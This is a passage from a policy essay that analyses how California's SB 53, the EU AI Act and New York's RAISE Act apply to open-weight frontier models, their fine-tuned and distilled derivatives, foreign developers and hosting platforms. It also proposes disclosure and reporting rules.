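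But the narrower reading leaves a gap. The House committees say that someone can strip the safeguards from a leading open-weight model for a few thousand dollars in compute. At the same prices, $3,000 buys about 2 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/46,000 of California's threshold. B could do this to A's model and publish the result without telling anyone. Lowering the compute threshold for modifiers would not help much, because any threshold low enough to cover B would also cover thousands of harmless projects. A better rule would require anyone who publishes a frontier model after deliberately removing its safeguards to disclose that they removed them.

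### The EU's one-third guideline

The European Commission regards someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of A's compute is 6.7 × 10^25 operations, which is about 670 times what B used and would cost more than $90 million.

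If B does not know A's compute and cannot estimate it, a fixed figure replaces the fraction:

- a third of 10^25 operations (3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk
- a third of 10^23 operations (3.3 × 10^22) if it does not

B is still far below the first figure. If it had spent its 10^23 operations on a smaller model with undisclosed compute, it would have passed the second figure and become a provider. The Commission defends a relative test by arguing that the same change takes more compute on a larger model. But the test doesn't add up successive modifications, so three modifiers in a row could each add 30% of A's compute, nearly doubling the total, without any of them becoming a provider.

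Anyone who modifies an ordinary model beyond the threshold has to document only their own changes. If the model has systemic risk, they must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties. The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee what such a large modification would do. This implies that the original developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, so its risk assessment ought to cover cheap fine-tuning.

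These guidelines date from July 2025 and appear to be current. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives them two later dates, April and July 2026, but the content it describes matches the 2025 text. The European Commission's web page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, mentions no revision. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* still gives the one-third rule but lists the two fallback figures as though they applied generally. On that reading, A's modifiers would become providers at a twentieth of the correct amount of compute. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the Commission says its approach may change as technology and the market evolve.

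### Distillation and New York's lost clause

C's small model takes about 4.8 × 10^22 operations to train. If B's version uses 500 billion parameters on each token, generating the training text takes another 10^24 operations. Both figures are far below California's threshold. A's compute doesn't count toward C's total because C trains new weights rather than modifying an existing model, although C's model may have learned a good deal of what A's model can do.

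Under the EU guidelines, a model that generates text normally counts as general-purpose above 10^23 operations. C is below that line if only the training counts and above it if the writing counts too. If A had made the same small model, the duties attached to it could be very different, because the Commission treats whatever a provider does to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model's life, and mentions distillation as one such technique.

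New York's original RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, tried to address distillation directly. According to DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025), it counted a model as a frontier model if the developer had used a frontier model to train it and had spent more than $5 million on compute, with no minimum number of operations. Cooley notes that the amended act drops this clause. The amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the clause will never apply to anyone.

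The clause would not have covered C, whose model cost about $1.5 million even with the writing included. The original act also applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. The clause was aimed at a richer company, such as one that had spent $150 million, including $40 million on a model distilled from A's. At the prices used here, $40 million buys about 2.9 × 10^25 operations. The original act would have required that company to publish its safety protocol. Under the amended act, the company has no duties for the distilled model, even if that model performs almost as well as A's.

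New York had some reason to drop the clause, because regulators would have found it hard to enforce. A company can distil a rival's model in secret. The House committees report that, according to federal investigations, major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. AI-written text is also all over the internet, so a developer can train on a frontier model's outputs unintentionally. Still, the clause obliged a developer to ask where its model's abilities came from. Legislators could restore part of that obligation with little extra burden by requiring developers to name, in their transparency reports, any model whose outputs they deliberately used for training, though this would reach only developers that the law already covers.

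### What the EU's open-source exemption covers

The EU's AI Act excuses open-source developers from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to businesses that build on the model, and, for developers outside the EU, appointing a representative there. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

For a model to qualify, its developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and must also publish information on its architecture and use. A model does not qualify if the developer charges for it, limits the licence to research or requires large users to negotiate separately. DeepSeek mainly uses the permissive MIT licence, which should qualify. The House committees say that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to make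 separate agreements, and those licences would not qualify.

No part of the exemption applies to a developer whose model has systemic risk, so A must provide the same documents as a company that keeps its weights private. That seems right, because the act's recitals justify the exemption by saying that published weights and information already provide transparency, and a reader cannot tell from a file of weights whether the model would help someone make a pathogen.

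The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk based on training compute, but some commentary wrongly uses parameter count. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), for example, says that leading Chinese models with at least 70 billion parameters are subject to the full systemic-risk duties. Covenant-72B exceeds that size, but its training used only about a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold.

### Developers abroad

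SB 53 contains no express territorial limit, but Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that a state law does not reach conduct outside the state. A court would have to decide whether a company in Beijing or Paris comes under the law by posting weights that Californians download. New York's act covers models "operating in whole or in part" in the state, which appears to include a Chinese model running on a server in Manhattan.

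Enforcement is the larger problem. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. IANS reports that Airbnb and DoorDash said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. A state therefore has no contract or payments to stop. On the narrower reading of SB 53, Airbnb has no duties either, so nobody in the United States has to describe the model's risks.

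The EU handles this better. Its rules apply wherever the developer is, and if a European company builds a foreign model into a product, the European Commission considers the developer to have placed the model on the EU market. A developer can avoid this by clearly excluding the EU, but then the company that sells the product becomes the model's provider. That makes someone in Europe responsible, although a small German software firm could hardly produce a risk assessment for a model it had only downloaded. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, but a developer with no assets in Europe might ignore such a request.

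All of this matters only for models above a threshold, and fewer are known to be than their reputations suggest:

| Open-weight model | Evidence on training compute | EU's 10^25 | States' 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (United States) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B | About 3 billion parameters used per token, going by its name | Almost certainly below | Almost certainly below |
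| DeepSeek-V4, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi models | No confirmed total | Not known to be above | Not known to be above |
| Mistral's Large 4 (France) | A trillion parameters | Not known to be above | Not known to be above |

A model that is not known to exceed a training-compute threshold may still exceed it. Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in October 2026, according to The Next Web, but the model's size alone does not show whether it passed the EU or California threshold. If it used all trillion parameters on every token, it would pass the EU's threshold after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens and California's after 17 trillion. If it used 40 billion parameters per token, it would need about 42 trillion and 420 trillion tokens. The Commission could at least easily enforce its rules against Mistral. In California, Mistral's duties would also depend on whether it had over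 $500 million in revenue the year before.

Compute can be a poor guide to which of these models deserve attention. According to the House committees, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools at about the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been too dangerous for general release. NIST, the US standards agency, called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks. The committees' chairmen are campaigning for American alternatives to Chinese models, but the findings came from the developer and NIST. Officials learned of the model's capabilities by testing it, which anyone can do once the weights are public.

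Governments can therefore produce some of the missing disclosures themselves. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Publishing test results for every leading open-weight model, wherever it was developed, would be more useful to a company choosing between them.

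### Do disclosure duties burden open release unfairly?

DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research and innovation and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves. Security teams can also run an open model on their own systems for defence. An open developer may earn nothing from its users, yet it must produce the same documents as a company that charges for use, and it must consider what others might do to the model. These duties might lead a company to keep its weights private, and the public would lose access to them.

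The complaint is weak for A because its training run cost about $280 million at the prices used here, so a framework and a transparency report add very little to its costs. The revenue test already spares smaller developers the expensive documents. The complaint is much stronger for B and for the student with $14, who could not supply most of the information. This is another reason to prefer the narrower reading of SB 53.

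There is also a good case for asking more of open developers before release. If a critic finds a serious mistake in a transparency report ten days after release, a closed developer can restrict the model, but an open developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. SB 53 lets both publish the report at release, which is too late for objections to affect an open model. A law could require the report 30 days before the weights are released, or require the developer to offer the model through its own servers first and publish what it learned. Either would delay open models by a month or so, which seems a small drawback given that releasing the weights cannot be reversed.

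DeepSeek has adopted something similar voluntarily. Its policy of December 2026 requires separate approval for hosting a model and for publishing its weights, and tests without service-level safeguards before any open release (TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026)). In each of four areas of risk, DeepSeek compares the new model with others:

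| Result of the comparison | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| At least as strong as that model, but behind the leading closed models | Extra analysis, safeguards, consideration of a phased release and approval by an ethics committee |
| Level with the leading closed models or ahead of them | Committee approval and documented evidence of a safety margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

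DeepSeek's policy requires future model cards to state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to release the model. This is close to what SB 53 requires, and goes further by including the reason for release. However, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026), DeepSeek will record its safety-margin analysis internally. ChinaTechNews adds that the company does not promise to publish the full analysis. A disclosure law would require at least a summary.

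The comparison with other models is also flawed, because if a rival publishes a dangerous model, every weaker model moves into the easiest tier. DeepSeek could reply that a weaker model adds little danger when a stronger one is already available. California's statute accepts that reasoning only in part. It excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", so a developer in California could not excuse its model by pointing to another developer's.

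### Duties for hosting platforms

The European Commission says that a developer who uploads a model to another company's site remains the provider. SB 53 also places its duties on developers, so the company hosting the model has no duties under either the EU rules or SB 53. But that company may be the only party that knows who published a derivative and how many people downloaded it.

A legislature could require large hosting sites to ask uploaders which models they had modified or distilled, keep a record of the answers, and link each frontier model to its transparency report. If a developer later found a serious flaw in its model, the site could warn people who had downloaded the model or published versions of it. The record would also help with tracing derivatives, which the House committees describe as difficult. However, uploaders could lie, and the site could not easily check their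 answers.

D could also refuse to list a frontier model until its developer had published a transparency report. This is one of the few ways to pressure a foreign developer, which may care more about reaching American users than about a fine. The developer could still post the weights on a site in another country or share them peer to peer, so the rule would mostly affect companies that want a respectable distributor.

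Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers can see how people use the models and can cut off a user's access. The law could require these companies to report critical safety incidents to the state and to the original developer, which would restore part of the monitoring that the developer gave up by releasing the weights. Someone planning an attack can avoid these companies by running a model on rented or purchased chips. But many ordinary users will prefer a hosted service, and without this requirement, nobody who learned of incidents there would have a duty to report them.
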